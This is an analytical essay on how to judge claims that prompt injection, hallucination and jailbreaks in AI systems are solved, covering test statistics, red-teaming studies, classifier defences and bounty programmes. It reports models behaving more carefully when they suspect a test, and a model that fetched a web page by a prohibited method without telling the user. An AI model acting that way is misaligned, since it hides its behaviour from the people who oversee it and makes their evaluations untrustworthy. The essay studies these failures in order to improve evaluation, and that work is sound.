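A clean test result can't rule out attack methods that the test didn't include. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 10% chance that some method the testers lack would beat the AI agent half the time. The result will be clean whether or not that method exists, so the chance is still 10% after 129 scenarios or 90,000, and a capable attacker's expected success rate stays at 5% or more. These numbers are invented, but 10% hardly seems pessimistic after the better-trained version of Shade beat Opus 5 in most of its coding attempts. Trials of the contrast agent don't have this problem, because patients don't search for new ways to react to it.

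Using the upper limit everywhere "to be safe" can also mislead. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme with about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, which made the danger look smaller than the 5.3% chance from an estimate based on everything the statisticians knew about the test. Similarly, a company that compared a new agent's upper limit with an old agent's average could end up keeping the more vulnerable one. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution so that people can use the part relevant to each decision.

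### Estimating what the testers have missed

When testers do find successful attacks, the pattern of their findings gives some evidence about what is left to find. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species their traps haven't caught yet. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies ecologists' statistics to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. Its main tools include the Good–Turing estimate.

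Suppose that testers have $n$ findings, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that have appeared exactly once, $f_1$. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, suppose we remove one finding at random. It would be new to someone who had seen only the others exactly when it is the only one of its kind, and the chance of picking such a finding is $f_1/n$.

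For example, two teams might each have 200 successful attacks. One team's collection contains 6 weaknesses that appear only once, so its next successful attack has about a 3% chance of exploiting a new one. The other team's collection contains 60 that appear only once, so its chance is about 30%. The second team has much more left to discover, even though both could report the same number of attacks.

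The estimate can also be used to calculate the failure rate that would remain after repairs. If 0.56% of attempts succeed and 3% of those successes exploit a weakness that isn't on the team's list, then about 1 attempt in 6,000 (0.017%) exposes an unlisted weakness. A developer that perfectly repaired everything on the list would still face roughly that rate, which is about five times the 0.0033% limit. Anthropic publishes the number of scenarios that attackers broke but not the number of distinct weaknesses they used, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Opus 5.

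In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme says the estimate covers the residual risk only from an attacker with no more resources and no better tools than the tester. Gray Swan's stronger attacker did not meet that condition in the coding test. Böhme also suggests that certifiers set limits on this residual risk and state on each certificate the conditions under which it holds, which is similar to the written claim described earlier.

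The estimate also depends on how testers sort their findings. If they count every rewording as a separate kind, almost every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. If their categories are too broad, the estimate falls towards zero and looks reassuring.

### A bigger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that rewordings can mislead developers as well as statisticians. It compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small language model and 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and collected 4,282.

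He and his colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods that neither copy had been trained on. Under whichever method worked best, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, while the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The study repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But outside the main comparison, the gaps were only one or two tasks. Even a gap of eight tasks would occur by chance roughly one time in ten if the two defences were equally good. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that simple attacks had already broken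 all 40 tasks on an unprotected model, so the failure rates describe known weak spots. The results still do little to support the common assumption that more successful attacks make better training material.

He and colleagues think the likely cause is that both tools, once they find an attack that works, repeat it in new words. Both tools reward variety, but they mostly measure it by differences in the text. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model sort each tool's successful attacks by technique. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far could explain a set of attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals, though its number of attacks kept growing. A new tool, PIPETTE, gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar technique, and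 its score reached about 0.60.

Agents trained with PIPETTE's attacks and training method resisted fixed attacks almost completely. Attackers that kept revising their text for around 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks. A developer that ran only the fixed attacks would have seen a nearly clean result and missed the remaining weakness.

The study also shows that a clean result can come from an agent that has become less useful. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks odd will pass almost any prompt injection test. Under one training method, the second model's completion rate on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, fell from about 40% to about 15%. PIPETTE's version of the first model avoided this drop, completing 65% of ordinary tasks against 62% before training. An attack success rate is much more informative when the developer also publishes the completion rate.

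### Models that recognise a test

Around the 500th email, Irarrázaval's assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". Some people had emailed to congratulate it on the experiment's popularity. When a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. If that makes the model more careful, its test results will look better than its behaviour in use.

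For example, if a model recognises 90% of test scenarios and never fails in those, only the remaining 10% are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Of 129 clean scenarios, about 13 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 2.3% to about 21%. Only about a tenth of any further scenarios of the same kind would count.

How much a clean prompt injection test shows depends on what made the model suspect it was being tested. If the model became suspicious because it noticed the planted instruction, it should notice a similar instruction in real use, and that caution is what the developer wants. If it became suspicious because the company names were obviously fake, or because it had just received hundreds of attacks in a row, that cue will be missing when a real attacker sends one well-written email. Irarrázaval's experiment had many cues of the second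 kind.

Developers can count how often a model says it might be in a test, but the count is hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and said the cause was unclear. Opus 5 may have suspected tests less often, or just mentioned its suspicions less often. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found cases in which Opus 5 appeared to be aware of a grader but didn't mention it, so the count of voiced suspicions is best read as a minimum.

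A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well, either. While Anthropic was using a near-final version of Opus 5 internally, the model fetched a web page by a method its instructions prohibited, and didn't tell the user. A tool that translates internal activity into text suggested the model was considering how a grader might see its actions, although it wasn't in training. If models often suspect a grader during ordinary work, which one incident can't establish, tests and real use may be more alike than the calculation above assumes.

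A more direct check would be to run some of the trials inside the real product. A developer could ask some users for consent to plant instructions in the web pages and emails their agents read during ordinary work. The instructions would have harmless goals, like those Kurakin and colleagues use, so a successful attack would do no damage. The agent would have few clues that it was being tested. If the same instructions worked more often there than in the laboratory, the difference would roughly measure how much the laboratory results overstate the agent's resistance.

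## Hallucination, a failure with no attacker

Developers can measure hallucination in real use, without planting anything, by having people check a random sample of the answers their chatbot gave last week. If 20 out of 1,000 answers contain a false statement, the rate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. The sample has the same mix of easy and hard questions as real use, which is the condition Littlewood and Strigini set for predicting reliability from tests. With no attacker, the rate won't jump because someone has had more practice at causing failures.

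Checking answers for hallucinations is slow, because a one-page biography can contain dozens of claims and an invented one looks much like a true one. Even if testers found no hallucinations in 3,000 answers, the rule of three says the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 false answers a day for a model that gives a million. The bigger obstacle to declaring the category solved is that the rate varies widely with the question, the tools the model can use and the tester's definition of a hallucination.

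### One model, many rates

Small changes in a question can double the hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on concepts that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Among the six main models, overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. However, models that often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline to explain real ones, so a low rate can partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

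The most widely quoted hallucination rates in 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Each answer is correct, incorrect or an abstention, such as "I don't know". The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers and abstentions. In June, the personal blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) listed rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

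GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Of the remaining 43%, it answered 86% wrongly, so about 37% of all its responses were false. That is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website Live in the Future mistakenly divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the ratio was about 1.5.

A model can also recall more facts than any other and still hallucinate often. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, the model ranked first on the benchmark for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

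By November the best rate was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Artificial Analysis still calculated the rate in the same way, Carbon gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. Artificial Analysis had revised the benchmark since June, so the June and November figures aren't strictly comparable, but a change of wording or scoring seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

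Even so, 4.2% on hard questions doesn't guarantee reliability on easy ones. In December, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) described Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so it got about 1 easy question in 13 wrong at least once. Willingness to say "I don't know" probably helps little on these questions, because a model has no obvious reason to abstain on a question it usually gets right.

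Theorists have another definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in one influential mathematical framework, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This definition counts true statements missing from Wikipedia as hallucinations, but not errors copied from it. That is a reasonable simplification for proving theorems, but a hospital checking the accuracy of its patient summaries would need a different definition.

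### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. It separates two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

The argument about pretraining begins with a task that is simpler than writing. Suppose a program sees a series of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random, and has to sort them. Any language model can do this, since it gives every possible statement a probability. The program calls a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

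$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements the program sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements the program classifies as valid.

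Sorting can go wrong in two ways. If the program accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces it fairly often. If the program rejects a valid statement, the model produces that statement too rarely. The missing probability goes to errors, except for at most $|V|/|E|$ spread over valid statements and an amount $\delta$ due to miscalibration. The 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the series.

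With birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model whose training data lacks someone's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. Spelling does follow patterns, and models seldom misspell words.

The reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate then gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms would lower that minimum by only about two percentage points, plus any miscalibration. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

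Some hallucinations have a different cause. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and reliably answers 1, which is correct. A better model fixed that error, but no model can work out a birthday that nobody has written down. Web search can find an obscure birthday, but it doesn't help a model count letters.

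The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because $\delta$ can be large. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a miscalibrated model could imitate the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training doesn't have this constraint. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

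Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

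They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right should then guess only if

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $c > t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

The follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the incentive by giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard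 improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

This shows that ordinary scoring penalizes a useful safeguard, but not that scoring is the main reason hallucination persists. Establishing that would require training otherwise identical models under the two scoring systems. Gemini 4 Carbon's result fits the theory, since the main AA-Omniscience score deducts a point for each wrong answer, which gives developers who compete on it a reason to make their models abstain. But Google could also have found a better method for other reasons.

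### Is Opus 5 better or worse than Opus 4.8?

The scoring rule helps explain how Opus 5 could be more accurate than Opus 4.8 and also hallucinate more. In Anthropic's tests of both models on the public part of AA-Omniscience, without web search, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If these are percentage points of all questions, as seems likely, Opus 5 gave about 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and so abstained on about 17 fewer.

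Whether that is progress depends on how heavily errors should count. If each error cancels out one correct answer, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8. If each error cancels out three, it scores 7 points lower. The two models tie when an error cancels out about 1.8 correct answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 65%. Someone trying to remember a film's name would probably prefer Opus 5, while a pharmacist checking a dose from the model's memory might prefer Opus 4.8. If an institution had set a maximum rate of false answers in advance, a more knowledgeable model could exceed it even though its predecessor had not.

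Opus 5 did better on other tests. One measured whether the model read the documentation before using an unfamiliar command-line tool, when a wrong guess could change a system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum, higher than any earlier Anthropic model. In a test of faulty data analysis, it noticed the flaw every time. So Opus 5 was more careful than its predecessors when it could look something up, even though it guessed more when it couldn't.

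Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Its researchers translated the internal activity of an earlier version of the model into text and found cases where the model seemed to register that it was inventing facts. If that is common, the model already contains at least some of the information it needs to abstain, which makes further reductions in hallucination look more feasible.

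### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Kalai and colleagues. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could produce. By their definition, a model hallucinates in that world if it gets at least one question wrong however much it is trained. They prove that every model hallucinates in at least one such world.

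The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate one, as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and list all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Now choose the truth. Let the correct answer to $s_0$ be anything except what $h_0$ would say, the correct answer to $s_1$ anything except what $h_1$ would say, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. A stronger version chooses each correct answer $f(s_i)$ so that

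$$f(s_i) \neq h_j(s_i) \quad \text{for all } j \leq i$$

Model $h_k$ is then wrong about $s_k$ and every question after it, which is infinitely many questions.

The proof sets the correct answers after the models' answers are fixed, like an examiner who writes the answer key after reading everyone's papers. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but users only need a model to be right about the actual one. The theorem also doesn't give a rate of hallucination. Infinitely many questions can still be a negligible share of what people ask, since most possible questions are longer than anyone would ever type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar reply, arguing that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

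Part of the result matters more in practice, because some problems take more computing time than any fast model has. For example, there are about a quadrillion strings of 50 characters that use only the letters a and b, so no chatbot could list them all correctly in a reply. It could decline, though, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, even though their definition, taken literally, would count "I don't know" as a hallucination because it isn't the correct answer. They also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from an outside database, although they consider it an open question how well that works at scale.

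The theorems rule out calling hallucination "solved" in the strictest sense, which would mean that a general-purpose model answering everything from its training alone is never wrong. I doubt that any serious developer would claim that. The theorems don't rule out a claim that the hallucination rate is below a stated limit, or a claim about a narrow set of questions backed by a database. Xu and colleagues also show that a model can't eliminate all its hallucinations just by checking its own answers.

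Both groups therefore allow for a model that declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. The practical question is how often users will accept that. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, which is presumably why Voss's comparison included only models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. A claim that hallucination is solved needs a similar minimum for correct answers, for the same reason that a claim about prompt injection needs a completion rate on ordinary tasks.

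### Two products sold as nearly free of hallucination

Legal publishers were among the first companies to say they had more or less solved hallucination. They relied on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The legal software company Casetext said its product did not make up facts, and an executive at Thomson Reuters said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

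Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them in advance so that they couldn't pick convenient ones later, and checked the answers by hand. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, at 65% of answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

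The publishers were right that RAG helps, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own. With about 200 questions, a rate of 17% is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between that rate and a claim of nearly zero. The choice of questions might explain some of it. Magesh and colleagues designed them partly to expose weaknesses, so lawyers' ordinary questions could well produce a lower rate.

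Much of the dispute is about definitions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything incorrect or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. LexisNexis's advertisement was about *linked citations*. If it meant only that each link led to a real document, it could have been true even though one answer in six was false. In one example, LexisNexis's tool applied the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, a real Supreme Court case that the court had since overruled. None of the publishers had released evidence for their claims, and their marketing often didn't define "hallucination".

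By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. Voss doesn't break the figures down by product, so they aren't evidence against the legal publishers' tools in particular. Some of the rise is probably due to judges paying closer attention. The number of incidents can also grow while every model improves, because more lawyers use AI.

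Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. He announced a settlement in September 2024. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed, among other things, to explain what any advertised accuracy measure meant and how it was calculated.

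The settlement didn't establish the true rate, but the advertised one would have been very hard to support. By the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 independently checked summaries without a single severe hallucination. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take a clinician 25,000 hours. The rate also depended heavily on what counted as a "severe hallucination". A wrong date for a routine scan might not count. Leaving out an allergy might kill someone, but it may not count either if the definition covers only invented statements.

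### Forecasts that it would be over by 2025

Some executives expected the problem to go away quickly. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience in India that it would take a year and a half to two years to make the problem much less serious, and that by then people would no longer be talking about it.

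People were still talking about hallucinations in September 2025, when Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote that they "continue to plague the field". Suleyman's forecast was wrong about chatbots in general, though he could point out that models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, and that he had said "largely". Neither man gave a rate, a set of questions or a definition, so there is no agreed way to measure how far off they were. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% might vindicate a forecast of "a much better place by late 2026" on one benchmark, but I wouldn't extend that to court filings.

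Forecasts like these can do damage if institutions plan around them. A hospital that expects hallucination to disappear within two years has little reason to pay for a way to check summaries, so it will later have little evidence of whether the problem is gone.

### A claim narrow enough to close

Hallucination as a whole looks too varied to close at the moment, but some parts of it don't. Consider a legal research tool whose developer wants to claim that every case it cites exists. In the form used earlier, without an attacker, the claim might read:

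> In this tool, fewer than 1 in 100,000 case citations shown to users refer to a decision that does not exist. The claim lapses if the developer changes the citation software or the case database goes a week without an update.

The developer could enforce this by scanning each finished answer for citations and removing any that aren't in the database before the user sees it. This would catch most invented cases, but the scanner could miss a citation in an unusual format, such as "the Smith decision from 1998". It might also accept an invented case name with a real volume and page number, unless it compares the whole citation with the record.

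In a stronger design, the model cites a case by choosing from the records that the database has returned, and ordinary software fills in the name, court and date. The scan stays in place to remove any case that the model mentions in its own words. Apart from such mentions, an invented citation would require an error in the database or in a fairly simple program, and engineers know how to look for both.

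Evidence for this claim is also easy to collect. A program can check every citation, so a heavily used tool might produce the required 300,000 clean results within days. The program should check them against a second, independent database, because checking against the original one wouldn't expose false entries in it. The developer would also have to count how often the tool removes real cases that the database lacks, such as unpublished decisions, because lawyers will switch the check off if that happens too often.

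With those figures in hand, I think the developer could justifiably close the claim and give the lookup to a maintenance team. Here is what it would leave open:

| Error | Does the lookup catch it? | What else might? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Yes | |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | No | Comparing the quotation with the text of the decision |
| The case is real but a later court overruled it | No | A database of later decisions that affect it |
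| The case is real but does not support the statement | No | Someone reading the case |
| The answer is false and cites nothing | No | Someone checking the law |

Invented quotations look like the next part of the problem to be solved, since ordinary software can also compare two pieces of text. Voss mentions a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A lookup would have caught the cases, and a text comparison could have caught the quotations.

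The fourth row is much harder. Deciding whether a case supports a statement takes legal judgement, and two competent lawyers may disagree. Another model could do a first check, but it might make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. The developer would have to keep measuring the error rate by having lawyers read samples of answers, and would probably have to accept a rate far higher than 1 in 100,000.

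Eliminating made-up cases can make misstatements about real ones more dangerous. An opposing lawyer can find out with one search that a case doesn't exist, but may have to read forty pages to find out that a real case doesn't support the statement citing it. Users are also likely to check fewer links once they all work. The developer should therefore publish the rate of unsupported statements next to the claim that every case exists, and avoid describing the product as "hallucination-free".

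## Jailbreaks, where the attacker adapts to the defence

A low error rate against jailbreaks this month may not last, because attackers who fail choose what to try next. A citation lookup's error rate this month is a good guide to next month's, because nobody tries to sneak invented cases past it.

A test on known attacks reports an average. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 known jailbreaks equally often on a new model, and 999 never work while one works 90% of the time. If $w_i$ is the share of attempts that use attack $i$, and $s_i$ is how often that attack works, the measured attack success rate is

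$$\sum_i w_i s_i = \frac{1}{1000} \times 0.9 = 0.09\%$$

An attacker who finds out which attack works uses only that one and succeeds 90% of the time. If they post it online, people with no skill succeed just as often. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that looked strong on fixed tests.

A claim about jailbreaks should therefore specify how much work it takes to find a successful attack and how much harm that attack makes possible. Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence on both from its Constitutional Classifiers programme.

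### 3,000 hours, then five days

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that adds two AI models to Claude. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's reply as it is generated and can cut it off partway. Both learn from examples that a language model writes, following a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution"). To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and retrains the two models.

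Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional leaked answer is much less useful than a method that works reliably.

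About 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype took an active part. Anyone who got answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions, but none contained answers to all ten.

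One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it, so Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report against the classifier. Excluding the report is fair when the claim is only about the classifier, but it should count against a claim about the whole product, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If experts find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without finding one puts the upper limit on that rate at one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100 people working ten hours each would find one on average.

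Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, as The Decoder reported. The defence held for five days. By the end, 339 participants had sent more than 300,000 messages, four had passed all eight levels, and one had found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic later acknowledged. This doesn't make the earlier test worthless, because its limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours is easily compatible with the outcome. But it would have been a mistake to treat 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak as evidence that none existed.

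Willison objected to requiring a jailbreak to work on every question, because one that worked on only some would still have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply with a simple model in which building a weapon takes many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But this calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent. An attacker who can get six particular answers can get them every time, and may find the other four in a library. The reply is also weaker for hacking, where one answer may be enough to do damage.

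### The cost of blocking

The prototype refused so much ordinary traffic that Anthropic couldn't have sold it. Later versions were far cheaper to run and refused far less.

| Version | Refusals | Extra computing | Human testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of all traffic | More than the next version | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Cheaper version, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | None in the paper | 4.4% of automated attacks worked, against 86% without it |
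| Two-stage version, January 2026 | 0.05% of harmless requests | About 1% | 1,700 hours | One high-risk weakness, no universal jailbreak |

The two results in the middle row are easy to mistake for one. The 3,000 hours figure is for the prototype and the 0.38% figure is for its cheaper successor, so no version had both results in January 2025.

The two-stage version uses little compute because a small detector, which reads Claude's internal activity, screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The detector can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since it doesn't make the final decision. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), outside testers, including the British and American governments' AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked several versions.

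An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users get refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a rate that most users never notice could still be a nuisance to chemists. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a very broad biology classifier, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the rules to let more harmless biology through. The low refusal rate of January's system evidently didn't carry over to a stronger model, so a developer should measure refusals of harmless requests again at each release.

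### Expert hours, bounties and new finds

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. For some kinds of harmful request, it also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gave the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

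The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the topic, so the drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that defences got worse. Davies reported about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$), so developers probably can't wait for smarter models to fix the problem and will have to keep funding safeguards.

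A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work to find would deter a casual attacker but not a professional, who could find it in one working day. If the professional publishes the method, the casual attacker can use it immediately. Expert hours also stop being a useful measure when attackers automate the search. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer should therefore report the attacker's computing costs and tools along with the hours.

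Measuring the cost of an attack in money combines labour and computing in one figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for far less, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. The ranking helps customers choose between models. But $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of an attack, and many criminal groups could afford it.

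A bounty that nobody claims gives similar evidence, as long as the reward is worth the effort. If a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find, the top prize of $15,000 in the first Anthropic test would have paid $15 an hour. Many experts could earn several times that elsewhere, so the prize might have gone unclaimed whether the defence took 1,000 hours to break or 100,000. A developer could learn more by raising the reward until someone claims it. Even then, the price would reflect only people willing to sell to the developer, who are unlikely to include someone planning an attack.

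A continuing bounty is more useful than a single contest because it keeps producing evidence as models and attacks change. In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bounty participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had spotted universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums.

The rate at which testers find new weaknesses can show whether attackers are running out of ideas. Anthropic reported one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts on the two-stage classifiers, over 1,700 hours of testing. The rate per hour is more informative than the rate per attempt, because testers could halve the latter just by sending twice as many hopeless messages.

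*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme for AI weaknesses and tried the jailbreaks it had collected. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall suggests progress against known attacks, but it is little evidence of how quickly someone could find a new one that works on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 also cut the testing short.

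### Grading what gets through

After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four questions:

| Factor | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
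| Breadth | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily get hold of the method |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which stops a company from explaining away a result it doesn't like.

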